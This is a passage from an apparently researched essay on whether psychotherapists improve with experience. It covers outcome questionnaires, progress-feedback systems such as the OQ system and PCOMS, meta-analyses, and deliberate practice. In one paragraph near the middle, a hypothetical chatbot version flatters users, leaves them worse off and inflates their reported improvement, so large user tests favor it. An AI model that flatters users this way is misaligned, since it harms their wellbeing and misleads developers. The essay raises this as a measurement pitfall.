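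There is older, less direct evidence that clients also conceal things on questionnaires. Hill and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Shedler and co-workers, who found that many people defensively report normal functioning when they are not functioning well. Clinicians' ratings of distress predicted physiological signs of distress better than people's own ratings did. Hill and colleagues also describe a "hello-goodbye effect", in which clients exaggerate their problems at first to show they need treatment, then play them down at the end because they want to stop. These clients' scores would improve even if their problems had not changed.

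### Improvement that would have happened anyway

Most clients get better while seeing a counselor, so it is natural for the counselor to take the credit, and often some of it is deserved. But people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a few months later without counseling.

Part of this is statistical. Lambert reports that outpatients average about 81 on the OQ-45 and that scores three weeks apart correlate at 0.84. Tom, the hypothetical client who started at 105, was 24 points above that average. If the correlation holds among outpatients and the group as a whole does not change, the best prediction for his next score is 81 + 0.84 × 24, or about 101. He would seem to have improved by about 4 points because an unusually high score is partly bad luck.

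Real changes in clients' lives matter more. Hill and colleagues cite Lambert's estimate that about 40% of the variation in outcomes comes from clients themselves and from events outside therapy. If a counselor at the center Goldberg and colleagues studied had introduced a useless breathing exercise, the counselor would still have seen clients improve by the usual 17 points or so.

### The approach nobody tried

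The counselor could tell whether the exercise helped only by knowing how the same clients would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A tennis player can hit the same serve again with a different grip, but a counselor who encouraged Maria to call her friend cannot repeat the session and discuss her sleep instead.

Comparing Maria with other clients can mislead the counselor, because counselors choose their approach to suit the client. If they give structured exercises to organized people and open-ended conversation to people in crisis, the exercises will seem to work better even if both approaches are equally good. Seeing more clients would not remove this bias.

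Early failures can also prevent later learning. Hogarth and colleagues call this the "hot stove" effect, because people avoid whatever burned them once. A counselor who asks an anxious client to practice facing a feared situation, and then loses the client, may not suggest it again. If the client left for some other reason, a counselor who has stopped suggesting the exercise will never find out that it wasn't to blame. Counselors will keep trying a useless method if a client happened to recover after it.

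Tracey and colleagues recommend that therapists state their guesses about a client explicitly and then look for evidence against them. This is sensible and would protect counselors from some of their own errors, but it wouldn't supply the missing comparison or bring back the clients who left.

### How well counselors judge their own results

Counselors might look for better information if they knew how little they had learned from experience. But according to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence depends heavily on whether their information fits together and much less on its quality. Counselors usually have a detailed and coherent story about each client, so they can feel confident even when their information is poor.

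The best-known test of counselors' judgment is Hannan and colleagues' *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), whose design Lambert describes. For three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 professionals predicted after each session whether the client would finish treatment worse than at the start, and judged whether the client was already worse. The professionals had practiced for an average of ten years since their doctorates. Both groups knew how the researchers defined deterioration on the OQ-45, but could not see their clients' scores. The researchers reminded them that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate.

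Of the 550 clients, 40 did. The therapists predicted deterioration for three and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction.

That result is not as bad as it looks. A therapist who answered "no" every time would have been right about 510 of the 550 clients, and the therapists were right about 509. With a base rate of 8%, it makes sense to answer "yes" only with strong evidence about a particular client. The therapists may have had suspicions that a yes-or-no question did not capture. Their errors on the other question are harder to excuse, because it asked only about the client's present state. By Lambert's account, therapists saw nearly 40% of clients as improved although those clients were reporting more symptoms than when they started. *Psychotherapy Expertise Should Mean Superior Outcomes and Demonstrable Improvement Over Time* (Goodyear, Wampold and colleagues, 2017)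 adds that the therapists in this study estimated that 91% of their clients had good outcomes, when the actual figure was 40%.

A statistical rule did far better at predicting deterioration. Lambert says it identified 36 of the 40 clients who got worse. Hannan and colleagues report in their summary that it found 85% of them by the third session and all of them by the end of treatment. But the rule used OQ-45 scores, which also defined deterioration, while the therapists had only the conversation to go on. A rule can also catch more of the clients who get worse by raising more false alarms, so the number it catches isn't enough to judge it. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the scoring software, which is another reason to want independent groups to replicate these results.

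Still, the result agrees with much other research. Kahneman and Klein cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with those of mechanical rules. The rules were better in 63 studies, about as good in 65 and worse in eight. People are good at finding strong, simple cues, but rules do better with weak cues because they apply them consistently.

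Hannan and colleagues' study shows that ten years of practice had not made the professional therapists good at these predictions. It doesn't show that trainees are better at them. A trainee made one correct prediction and the professionals made none, but the two groups were too small for a fair comparison.

Hatfield and colleagues studied therapists' session notes instead of asking therapists for predictions. They read the notes from 70 sessions in which a client's OQ-45 score was at least 14 points worse than at intake. The notes mentioned deterioration in 15 of these sessions, or 21%. In two of the 70, the therapist had written that the client was better. The researchers then looked at sudden changes that would be easier to notice, in which a client's score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session. The notes mentioned deterioration in 13 of these 41 cases, or 32%.

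Therapists don't write down everything they notice, so these figures probably underestimate what they knew. The figures also come from a single university center, and one researcher did the coding. But a jump of 30 points is more than twice the threshold for reliable change, and it ought to appear in a clinical record more than a third of the time. Therapists who noticed deterioration didn't always change their plan, either. Of the 21 notes in the first set that mentioned deterioration or listed the score, only four recorded a change in how the therapist was delivering the treatment, and five recorded a decision to continue as before.

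Counselors also rate themselves highly compared with their colleagues. In *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) asked members of several mental health professions to compare their skill with that of others in their field. There were 129 respondents, according to Therapy Meets Numbers' *Where are the below average therapists*. A quarter placed themselves at the 90th percentile, the average self-rating was around the 80th, and nobody rated themselves below the 50th.

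The sample is small, and the researchers did not measure anyone's results, so they cannot say which respondents were wrong. A survey like this might attract unusually good therapists, but it would have to attract only good ones for all the ratings to be accurate. The estimates of clients' progress are also hard to believe. Lambert says that therapists typically report good outcomes for about 85% of their clients, while measured rates are about two-thirds in clinical trials and closer to one-third in routine care. Some of this gap comes from different definitions of improvement, because a therapist may count a client as improved after an eight-point drop in score, which is too small to qualify under the reliable change index.

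Experience does not seem to fix the problem. In a 2015 survey by Parker and Waller that Hill and colleagues describe, older and more experienced clinicians rated themselves as more skilled than younger ones did. Only 195 of the 801 clinicians they approached answered, so confident people may have been more willing to reply. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a small but statistically significant link between their confidence and their accuracy.

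If overconfidence hinders learning, doubt might help. *Love Yourself as a Person, Doubt Yourself as a Therapist?* (Nissen-Lie, Rønnestad and colleagues, 2015) examined how much 70 therapists doubted their professional abilities and how kindly or harshly they treated themselves as people. Clients' relationship problems improved more with therapists who doubted their work, if those therapists were also kind to themselves. Nissen-Lie said in an interview for *The paradox of professional humility*, an article from the British counseling association BACP, that the researchers had expected less doubt to be better. They had also found that clients viewed the collaboration more favorably when their therapists had more doubts about their work.

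Nissen-Lie and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. It depends on a combination of two traits among 70 people and might not hold in a larger sample. Therapists who admit to difficulties may also be more observant, in which case encouraging others to doubt themselves would achieve little. The study compared therapists with one another and did not test whether the doubtful ones improved faster over the years. Doubt may lead counselors to look for better feedback, but they would still need a source of it.

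### Whether outcomes should define expertise

All of this assumes that a good counselor is one whose clients get better. Hill and colleagues object to making that the only test. They define expertise as performing at the highest level of skill and effectiveness, and propose eight criteria for recognizing it. They rank performance in the session first, how the therapist thinks about clients second, and client outcomes third. They give less weight to experience, personal qualities, credentials, reputation and self-assessment.

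They argue in part that the critics used the wrong evidence. Much of what Tracey and colleagues cited in 2014 concerned clinical judgment, such as the accuracy of diagnoses, and a mediocre diagnostician might still treat people well. This is a fair point, and Tracey and colleagues conceded in 2015 that nobody had shown that more accurate judgments lead to better outcomes. But the objection does not apply to the studies that tracked therapists' results over time.

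Hill and colleagues' other objections concern outcomes themselves. Most therapists have no standardized outcome data. Clients' scores also depend on what else happens in their lives, and because clients are rarely assigned to therapists at random, a therapist with good results may have had easier clients. Questionnaires often concentrate on symptoms, but people also come to therapy to understand themselves or find more meaning in life. Clients may also fill in the forms hastily or defensively. Hill and colleagues would therefore supplement questionnaires with reports from therapists, relatives and trained observers, and with facts such as days missed from work.

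Goodyear and colleagues, a group that includes the critics from 2014, reply with a parable about a distant planet whose inhabitants play a game called Archarios, alone, in 50-minute sets. Each player keeps score in their own way. Over the years, players become more articulate about the game but no better at it, and the average player thinks they are better than 80% of the others. A board of elders certifies the young. Goodyear and colleagues ask whether anyone on this planet could be an expert. Hill and colleagues suggest that the top 10% of therapists might count as experts. By that criterion the planet would always have experts, because some players would rank in the top 10% even if none of them played well.

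Goodyear and colleagues also say that ratings of a therapist's skill have little relation to how clients do. They compare these ratings to judging a runner by style. Emil Zátopek rolled his head and let his tongue hang out as he ran, but he won three gold medals at the 1952 Olympics. Raters may also disagree about what good therapy looks like, since a psychodynamic therapist may admire a session that a cognitive behavioral therapist would find aimless. Goodyear and colleagues accept that outcome questionnaires have faults, but ask what would be better, given how poorly therapists judge their clients' progress. They add that one such questionnaire, the OQ-45, covers more than symptoms.

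Goodyear and colleagues are more persuasive in arguing that the final test of expertise should be whether clients improve. A therapist whom colleagues admire but whose clients stay ill is not an expert in any sense a client would care about. Hill and colleagues are still right that outcomes are hard to measure and interpret, and this difficulty matters even more for learning than for defining expertise. If researchers with thousands of records struggle to separate a therapist's effect from everything else in clients' lives, a therapist with a few dozen clients has very little chance of doing so.

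### Noise and bias

A new job or sudden bereavement can make a client's score too good or too bad. This noise tends to cancel out over many clients, but defensive answers and missing scores from clients who drop out bias the average in one direction, however many clients there are.

A calculation, which does not come from any of the studies, shows how serious noise is for one counselor. Suppose that a counselor becomes slightly better, so that clients' average pre-post *d* rises by 0.1, or nearly two points on the OQ-45. The counselor wants to detect this gain by comparing clients from an earlier and a later period. For an 80% chance of success with the usual 5% two-sided test, the number of clients in each period is

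n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

Here s is the standard deviation of individual clients' change and g is the true gain. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5% test and 0.84 for the 80% chance. In the data that Goldberg and colleagues used, s was about 1.10. If g is 0.1, n is 2 × 7.84 × 1.21 / 0.01, or about 1,900 clients in each period.

The therapists in that study had an average of 39 clients each in total. Even if every client filled in the questionnaires, a counselor with 100 new clients a year would need 38 years. Adjusting for how distressed clients were at the start would reduce the number somewhat, but not nearly enough. With 39 clients split evenly between two periods, a counselor could reliably detect a gain only if it were about 1.0 or more in *d*, which is more than the average client's entire improvement. Counselors therefore cannot tell from their own results whether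 a modest change in their methods was for the better.

A large chatbot service would not have this difficulty. If a million people discussed their problems with a chatbot and one in a hundred completed a questionnaire before and after, the developer would have 10,000 pairs of scores, more than enough to detect a gain of 0.1. The developer could also randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot to see how another approach would have worked.

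But a large sample helps only if the signal measures the right thing. Suppose that a new version of a chatbot is more flattering, and that its users end up worse off by 0.1 in *d*. With an accurate but noisy signal, the developer will usually discover this, given enough users. Now suppose that flattery also makes users report 0.2 more improvement than they have really had. The new version will seem to be better by 0.1. With the same standard deviation of 1.10, the chance that the worse version comes out ahead is as follows:

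| Users who try each version | Accurate but noisy signal | Biased signal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 61% |
| 200 | 18% | 82% |
| 1,900 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

With 20 users, the result from either signal is close to chance. With 1,900, the accurate signal almost always identifies the worse version, while the biased one almost always makes it look better. Hogarth and colleagues similarly argue that larger samples may not help people who learn from systematically unrepresentative cases. A counselor with a biased signal sees too few clients to be misled very far, but a developer has enough users to act on the mistake with confidence.

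## Tracking each client's progress and telling the counselor

If counselors can't reliably tell from conversation which clients are getting worse, a clinic can use progress feedback, in which clients regularly fill in a questionnaire during treatment and the counselor (sometimes the client too) sees the results. *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* (2023) divides the procedure into three phases: collecting the data, feeding it back and adapting the therapy. Software can handle most of the first two phases, but the third depends on the counselor.

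Lambert traces his system to a consulting job for a large American company that managed mental health care. The company wanted to measure how its patients fared and to spend less on overseeing their treatment. Tracking patients' scores would let its case managers concentrate on those who were not responding and leave the other patients' therapists alone. Lambert therefore built the system to find clients in trouble, not to make therapists better in general.

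### From a questionnaire to an alert

In Lambert's OQ system, the client fills in the OQ-45 just before each session, and software scores it so the counselor can see the result before the session starts. The software compares the score with an expected recovery curve, which is the usual course of scores among past clients who were equally distressed at the start. Suppose clients who begin at 82, like the hypothetical Maria, average 74 by the fourth session. If Maria scores 78 at that point, she is improving a little more slowly than average but is within the normal range. If she scores 95, she has probably crossed the boundary beyond which past clients tended to do badly, and the software marks her as not on track.

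Some newer systems tailor the curve more closely to the individual patient. The Trier Treatment Navigator, from a German university, bases its curve on a set number of past patients who most resemble the new one. The boundary moves during treatment, because a score that is ordinary in the second session may be worrying in the twelfth. *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* gives an example in which a patient's symptoms cross the boundary at the ninth session.

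A counselor can't tell from an alert why the client is struggling. In the OQ system, a client who is not on track fills in Lambert's second questionnaire, the Assessment for Signal Clients. Its 40 items cover the alliance, motivation, social support and stressful events, and the counselor sees which areas and which single answers are worrying. Lambert considers the single answers more useful because they give the counselor a more specific idea of what to change than a low alliance score does. For example, a counselor who learns that a client does not feel welcome can greet that client more warmly. The counselor also gets a decision tree of what to check and a list of possible responses. Researchers call this package clinical support tools.

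*Collecting Client Feedback* (Lambert and Shimokawa, 2011) describes one client whose progress was tracked by the system. A first-year student came to a university counseling center anxious about grades that had put her on academic probation. Her therapist noticed that she had become engaged to be married very quickly. He also thought she relied on him for support that her mother should have been giving, including help with decisions about the wedding. As the wedding approached, her progress scores worsened and the software produced a red alert. The accompanying message warned that she might drop out or finish treatment badly. It advised the therapist to review the alliance, her readiness for change and her social support, and to consider changing or intensifying her treatment or referring her for medication.

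Her answers to the second questionnaire also put social support in the red. The therapist had suspected from the start that she got on badly with her father, but he now learned that both parents disapproved of her fiancé and did not support the wedding. He changed the treatment to help her improve her relationship with them, and her scores eventually improved. The case illustrates how the parts fit together, but it is weak evidence that they work, because the system's developers chose it and the student might have felt better after the wedding anyway.

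### A shorter system that rates the session too

The other widely studied system is the Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS). At the start of each session, the client marks four ten-centimeter lines to show how well life is going personally, in close relationships, socially and overall. At the end, the client marks four more lines to rate the session, including the bond with the counselor, the topics and goals, and the counselor's approach. The client and counselor usually look at the marks together and discuss them right away.

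With PCOMS, a counselor can learn about a problem in the relationship before the client's symptoms get worse, whereas the OQ system measures the relationship only after an alert. But clients usually mark the lines in front of the counselor, which may make it harder to criticize. PCOMS also seems to flag clients as at risk very often. In three early studies that Lambert and Shimokawa reviewed, it flagged 36% to 75% of cases, compared with 11% to 33% in studies of the OQ system. If most clients are flagged, the counselor learns little about which of them need extra attention.

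### Why a gap should prompt a change

In a 1996 paper, Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory, which holds that people adapt when they notice a gap between a result and a standard. They also pooled studies of feedback going back to the 1930s. Lambert and Shimokawa report that the average benefit in these studies was a *d* of 0.41, mostly on tasks such as puzzles and memory tests.

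A counselor who notices a gap may also explain it away. Lambert and Shimokawa draw on Riemer and Bickman's later version of the theory, in which clinicians can dismiss feedback they don't find credible, decide the goal was less important than they had thought, or conclude the client is too resistant to benefit. Clinicians are more likely to change the treatment if they trust the source, believe they can reach the goal, and receive concrete suggestions.

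In *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021) derive several predictions from the theory. Feedback should help little when clients are already progressing well, because there is no gap between expected and actual progress to notice. An expected recovery curve should help more than a raw score, which doesn't show that gap. Immediate feedback should work better than feedback that arrives a week late, and support tools should help further because they are specific.

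### Results from 58 studies

To test these predictions, de Jong and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Clients whose treatment included feedback improved more than clients who had the same kind of treatment without it (*d* = 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). This is about three points on the OQ-45 if clients' intake scores have a standard deviation of 21. For clients who were not on track, the effect was *d* = 0.17.

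| Type of feedback | Benefit for all clients (*d*) | Benefit for clients not on track (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Raw scores | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Expected recovery curve | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Curve and support tools | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Delayed | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| OQ system | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| PCOMS | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The evidence supported the predictions only moderately. Support tools had a clear advantage among clients who were not on track, as the theory implies. But this result comes from six studies, and only studies of the OQ system used such tools, so other features of that system may have contributed. Among all clients, immediate feedback looked better than delayed feedback, though chance could explain the gap. Timing made no difference for clients who were not on track.

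The theory has most trouble explaining why 0.15 and 0.17 are so close. De Jong and colleagues had expected a much larger benefit for clients who were falling behind. They may not have found one because, as the last two rows of the table suggest, the OQ system helps mainly clients who are not on track, while PCOMS helps mainly those who are. A counselor who discusses a client's marks every week may communicate better with that client even when the client is progressing as expected. If so, PCOMS works largely by starting a conversation, and feedback intervention theory describes only the OQ system well.

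Part of the measured benefit may also come from the choice of questionnaire. The average *d* was 0.19 when researchers judged success with the questionnaire the counselor saw, but 0.08, with a confidence interval that reached zero, when they used a separate one. In the PCOMS studies, the benefit was 0.35 on the system's own four lines and 0.15 on other measures. The lines may be more sensitive to change, but clients who have discussed them with the counselor every week may also want to show the counselor that things are going well.

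Results for outcomes other than symptoms were mixed. About 20.9% of clients dropped out with feedback and 24.5% without it. These figures include both clients who left treatment and clients who only left the study. In the randomized trials alone, the difference was not statistically significant. With feedback, 4.6% of clients deteriorated, compared with 5.4% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. Feedback did not change the average length of treatment.

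Only four studies followed clients after treatment ended. Their pooled benefit was 0.18, but was not statistically significant and fell to 0.09 without a Norwegian trial of couple therapy by Anker and co-workers. Lambert and Shimokawa describe that trial, in which half of 205 couples used PCOMS. Six months after treatment, 18.4% of the couples with feedback had separated or divorced, compared with 34.2% of the others. This result is striking because separation is harder to exaggerate than a client's self-rating marked on a line. However, more than a quarter of the couples did not answer the follow-up, and some had come to therapy to end their relationship in the best possible way.

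The results of the 58 studies varied far more than chance would explain. American studies found about twice as much benefit as studies elsewhere (0.23 against 0.11), and the estimated effect shrank by about 0.02 with each later year of publication. In some newer studies the control group also gets light monitoring, which would reduce the measured difference between the groups. De Jong and colleagues tested many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

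### Why the reviews disagree

Lambert's research group reported much larger benefits. Lambert and Shimokawa summarize a 2010 analysis of six of the group's OQ studies, which included 6,151 clients. Among clients who were not on track, 20% deteriorated if the therapist had no feedback, 9% if the therapist had feedback, and 6% if the therapist also had support tools. The share who made a clinically significant improvement was 22% without feedback, 38% with feedback, and 53% with feedback and support tools. The benefit was *d* = 0.53 for feedback alone and *d* = 0.70 for feedback with support tools.

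These figures are high partly because they cover only clients who received and completed the treatment. *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* reports that the same 2010 analysis found 0.28 and 0.44 for everyone assigned to each group. The figures also leave out on-track clients, who are the majority in any clinic. Two of the six studies were not randomized.

Lambert and co-workers' later review, from 2018, was broader. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy counts 15 studies of the OQ system and nine of PCOMS in it. De Jong and colleagues report that the review found an overall benefit of 0.14 for the OQ system, almost exactly their own average, and a benefit of 0.33 for clients not on track. When they reanalyzed the studies behind the 0.33 with their statistical method, they got 0.36. Their own estimate for clients not on track is therefore so much lower because of the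 studies they chose, not their method. They had included more studies of PCOMS, which does little for these clients.

Kendrick and co-workers were the most skeptical, in a 2016 review for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found no overall effect of feedback on symptoms, but did find a benefit of 0.22 for clients who were not on track. They limited the review to common mental disorders, which excluded a number of studies of patients with other conditions. McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Routine outcome monitoring and clinical feedback in psychotherapy*, describe the review as finding insufficient evidence, and concede that many studies in the field are small and of low quality.

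So the reviews differ more in their conclusions than in their estimates. A more recent meta-analysis of 31 randomized trials, by Rognstad and co-workers, again found effects of 0.14 overall and 0.29 for clients not on track. Feedback seems to have a small average benefit, and probably a larger one for clients who are falling behind if their counselors also get help deciding what to do.

That benefit may not extend to the most seriously ill. *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas, Wolpert et al., 2025), a review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for common mental health problems. Some studies of very severe conditions, such as personality disorders treated in hospital, found no benefit and possibly harm. The review also suggests that alerts might demoralize counselors who get no advice on how to respond. In a 2018 trial in English primary care, access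 to alerts improved the results of clients who were not on track, but the therapists had also learned how to resolve such problems with their supervisors.

### A trial in four Dutch centers

Bovendeerd, De Jong and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the effect of psychotherapy through systematic client feedback*, set out to avoid two weaknesses of earlier PCOMS trials. None of the researchers had a stake in PCOMS, and they measured success with the OQ-45 instead of PCOMS's own scales. They randomly assigned two of four Dutch outpatient centers to add PCOMS to their usual brief therapy and analyzed data from 1,733 patients. Therapists in the PCOMS centers had a day and a half of training and practiced using the system for some months before the trial began.

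After a year, patients had improved by an estimated 24.9 points on the OQ-45 with PCOMS and 19.6 points without it. About three-quarters of the extra 5.25 points came in the first three months. PCOMS did not change patients' satisfaction, perhaps because patients without feedback already rated their treatment 8.6 out of 10. It did not significantly change dropout, cost or length of treatment either.

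Therapists often did not use PCOMS as planned, which makes the benefit puzzling. Of the 792 patients who could have had it in at least three sessions, only 206 (26%) did. The rate was 52.7% in one center and 5.0% in the other, where three of eight therapists went on long-term sick leave while referrals rose sharply. The remaining therapists told their supervisor that they were struggling to meet minimum standards of care. If the whole benefit had gone to a quarter of the patients, each of them would have had to gain about 20 extra points. Yet when Bovendeerd and colleagues compared only patients treated according to plan, the benefit was 5.5 points, about the same as the overall benefit.

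Many of the other patients used PCOMS once or twice, and even that may have helped them early in treatment. But the centers may also have differed in some other way. There are only six ways to assign two of four centers to PCOMS, so if feedback had no effect and two centers were going to do better that year anyway, there was a one in six chance that both would be in the PCOMS group. The four centers' outcomes had not differed significantly the year before, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The trial is encouraging, but less conclusive than its size of 1,733 patients suggests.

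### Reports that nobody uses

The Dutch center with the sick therapists is an extreme case of a common problem. In an earlier Dutch trial from 2012, which de Jong and colleagues describe in their meta-analysis, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback reports, and only those therapists' clients benefited. The other therapists might not have achieved the same benefit by reading their reports, because therapists who choose to use feedback may also be more attentive in other ways. Bickman and colleagues ran another trial at two sites, and feedback had no effect at the one where staff never got the system working properly.

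Counselors have reasons for ignoring reports. McAleavey and colleagues cite studies in which therapists used feedback more if they thought the measures were valid and practically helpful. Some clients told researchers that they had adjusted their answers to send the therapist a message or manage the impression they made, and a counselor who suspects this may well trust the scores less. Clients are also skeptical of questionnaires that their counselor never mentions.

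A clinic therefore has to do more than hand out forms. *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025), the Center for Psychotherapy Research's summary of a meta-analysis of 47 interview-based and other qualitative studies, concludes that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists work the measurements into their sessions. Part of the skill is using the system at all. Bovendeerd and colleagues cite a 2018 trial by Brattland and co-workers in which therapists followed the PCOMS procedure more closely over time.

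### Helping this client and learning for the next

Miller (2021), in *Do We Learn from Our Clients?*, reports that in large long-term studies, therapists of all kinds considered learning from clients the most important influence on their development. One might expect progress feedback to speed up this learning, since it corrects some of the false impressions counselors get from conversation.

But feedback can help a client without making the counselor better with the next one. The therapist who treated the engaged student might have drawn a general lesson from her case, such as to ask anxious students early what their families think of their plans. Or he might have helped her with her parents and treated everybody else as before. Her scores would look the same either way. If he didn't draw a general lesson, he would need another alert to notice the same problem in another client.

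The evidence on how feedback works fits both possibilities. The 2025 review by de Jong and colleagues describes a trial in which clinicians estimated, at the first, fifth and tenth sessions, how likely each client was to improve reliably. Clinicians without feedback were too optimistic throughout, while those who received alerts and support tools had lower expectations by the tenth session. This suggests that alerts corrected their view of clients they already knew, but it does not show whether they began with more realistic expectations of later clients.

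Most of the evidence on whether feedback works can't show whether therapists learn from it, and the design of the OQ trials can even hide learning. In those trials, the same therapists saw some clients with feedback and others without it, so that differences between therapists would not distort the comparison. Suppose that a therapist's clients at first improve by an average of 17 points without feedback and 20 with it. Over the next year, the therapist learns something from the alerts that is useful with everyone, and the averages rise to 19 and 22. The researchers would still measure a three-point benefit from the help feedback gave to particular clients, but they would miss the therapist's two-point improvement with all clients.

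If a trial assigns therapists, rather than clients, to feedback or usual care, lessons from feedback can't easily benefit the control clients. Delgadillo, Nissen-Lie and De Jong (2025) used data from an English trial of this kind in *An examination of therapists’ professional characteristics as moderators*. However, clients in the feedback group benefit both from their own alerts and from anything their therapist learned from earlier clients, and a single comparison of the two groups can't separate these effects.

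The nearest evidence about therapists themselves comes from *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* (Delgadillo, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2022), which combined six trials with 131 therapists and 4,549 clients. Differences between therapists accounted for 1.1% of the variation in clients' final OQ-45 scores, and feedback reduced this to 0.9%. If clients' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, this 18% reduction means the standard deviation of therapists' averages fell only from about 2.1 points to 1.9.

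The smaller gap, together with better results overall, suggests that less effective therapists gained more from feedback. They may have learned to counsel better, or the alerts may have caught mistakes that they continued to make. A spelling checker narrows the gap between good and bad spellers even if the bad ones never learn to spell. The analysis compared therapists' results with and without feedback but did not follow them from one client to the next, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

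Long-term records are more relevant. The therapists Goldberg and colleagues followed had access to their clients' scores and still did not improve, but the study did not test whether using that feedback well would have helped.

There is also reason to expect counselors to learn little from alerts alone. If a counselor sees 39 clients, the average in that study, and between 11% and 33% of them trigger an alert, the counselor gets between four and 13 alerts. One may concern a lost job, another a weak alliance, and another a client who does not want to be in therapy. With so few and such varied cases, a counselor could respond sensibly to every alert and still find no pattern to apply to other clients.

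Researchers could test directly whether therapists learn anything lasting from seeing their clients' scores. They could give one group of therapists this feedback for a few years while another group worked without it, then have both treat new clients without feedback and see whether the first group did better. De Jong and colleagues' meta-analysis covers symptoms, dropout, deterioration and length of treatment, but no test of this kind. Bovendeerd and colleagues propose studying what happens when feedback stops after the first three months with a client, but the therapist would still be treating that same client, and their aim is to save therapists work.

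Miller, Hubble and colleagues warn in *Beyond Measures and Monitoring* that the enthusiasm for measurement may overlook what matters, because a tool is only as good as the therapist who uses it. Miller himself helped to develop PCOMS. The support tools may show a counselor that a client feels criticized, and the decision tree may suggest talking about it. But if the counselor becomes defensive whenever a client complains, that conversation could go badly, and another alert would not teach the counselor how to have it.

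## Practising specific skills with expert correction

A counselor who becomes defensive when clients complain can rehearse those moments, much as a pianist rehearses a difficult passage. Psychologists call this deliberate practice, which means repeating one weak skill outside normal work, with correction from a coach or another source. K. Anders Ericsson and his co-workers developed the idea by studying violinists and other high performers. They argued that, to improve, people have to attempt things slightly beyond their ability, get feedback on each attempt, and keep refining their performance over a long period.

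Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) apply this to therapists in *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy*. Their version requires a learning goal based on the therapist's own weaknesses, guidance from a coach, immediate and continuing feedback, and repeated refinement.

### Rehearsing a reply to an angry client

Ben, the invented client whose OQ-45 score rose from 75 to 90, angrily tells his counselor in the sixth session that he feels worse than when he started and that all she does is sit there. She explains that therapy often takes time, and he doesn't come back.

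The counselor had recorded the session with Ben's permission, and now she watches it with a coach. She remembers being calm and kind, but on the recording she starts talking before Ben has finished and goes on for almost a minute. One bad moment may not mean much, so they look at sessions with other unhappy clients and find that she does the same with them.

Next they choose the goal of acknowledging a complaint before explaining anything. "Be more empathic" would be too vague to practice, because neither of them could tell whether a given reply had achieved it.

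Then the coach plays Ben and repeats his complaint, the counselor answers, and they stop. On her first attempt she says she is sorry he feels that way, but progress is rarely steady. The coach points out that the second half of the sentence takes back the first. On the next attempt she says it must be frustrating, then asks whether he has tried the exercise from last week. This is warmer, but it changes the subject. On the third she says that he has come for six weeks and feels worse, that she is glad he told her, and that she would like to know what she has missed. The coach now makes the task harder by shouting, or by complaining that she only asks questions. She can make a dozen attempts in half an hour, which may be more than she would get with clients in a year.

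Between meetings she practices alone. When another client gets angry, she and the coach look at the new recording. Over the following months they also check whether clients who complain stay in treatment and get better.

Miller and colleagues describe an exercise in which therapists watched a short video of a client who was angry with them and answered as if they were in the room. Two independent raters scored each reply on a standard relationship scale, and the therapist received specific advice based on the scores. Over five attempts, the replies gradually became warmer, more empathic and more collaborative. Therapists who only reflected on their own replies did not improve.

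The coach corrects one reply at a time, within seconds, so the counselor gets the rapid, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. But she learns only whether she did what the coach wanted, not whether clients benefit. Deliberate practice therefore depends on the coach already knowing which replies help.

### Why ordinary training is different

Seeing clients all day gives a counselor little of this kind of practice. Ben needs an answer at once, so his counselor can't try out different answers first. Under pressure, she will probably give her usual one.

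Workshops allow more time to think, but many offer few chances to practice and get feedback. Norouzian (2023) reports in a doctoral thesis that training in motivational interviewing, a method for helping people who are ambivalent about change, typically produces modest gains that soon fade without further support. Miller and colleagues say there is no evidence that the continuing education required for therapists to keep their licenses affects their results.

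Ordinary supervision comes closer, because an experienced colleague gives advice. But a supervisor who relies on the counselor's account of a session will hear about a defensive reply only if the counselor noticed it. The discussion may also produce a plan for Ben rather than a skill the counselor can use with any client. This might explain why the closely supervised trainees in Zumbul and Kivlighan's study seemed to help their current clients without getting better results with later ones.

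Vaz, McLeod and Nissen-Lie (2025), in *Rethinking Psychotherapy Training and Supervision*, call the research on supervision mixed and often disappointing. In a 2016 study that Miller and colleagues cite, Rousmaniere and co-workers analyzed data on 6,521 clients, 175 therapists and 23 supervisors. Supervision did not contribute significantly to client outcomes, and the supervisor's experience and qualifications made no difference. All of these therapists had a supervisor, so the study cannot show how they would have done without one. It suggests, though, that few of the supervisors had a much better method than the rest.

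### Gains in skill

The best evidence that deliberate practice improves therapists' skills comes from randomized trials with simulated clients. In 2021, Westra and co-workers compared a deliberate practice workshop with a traditional one. Therapists in the practice workshop were more likely to respond well when a client resisted the treatment, immediately afterwards and three months later. This was a demanding comparison because the control group was also trained. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the trial included no real clients.

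In a 2020 trial by Perlman and co-workers, deliberate practice improved therapists' interpersonal skills more than a traditional workshop did. This is promising because therapists who score higher on the skills measure used in the trial tend to have better client outcomes. But therapists who already have these skills may differ in other ways from those who learn them through training, so raising a therapist's score may not help clients as much.

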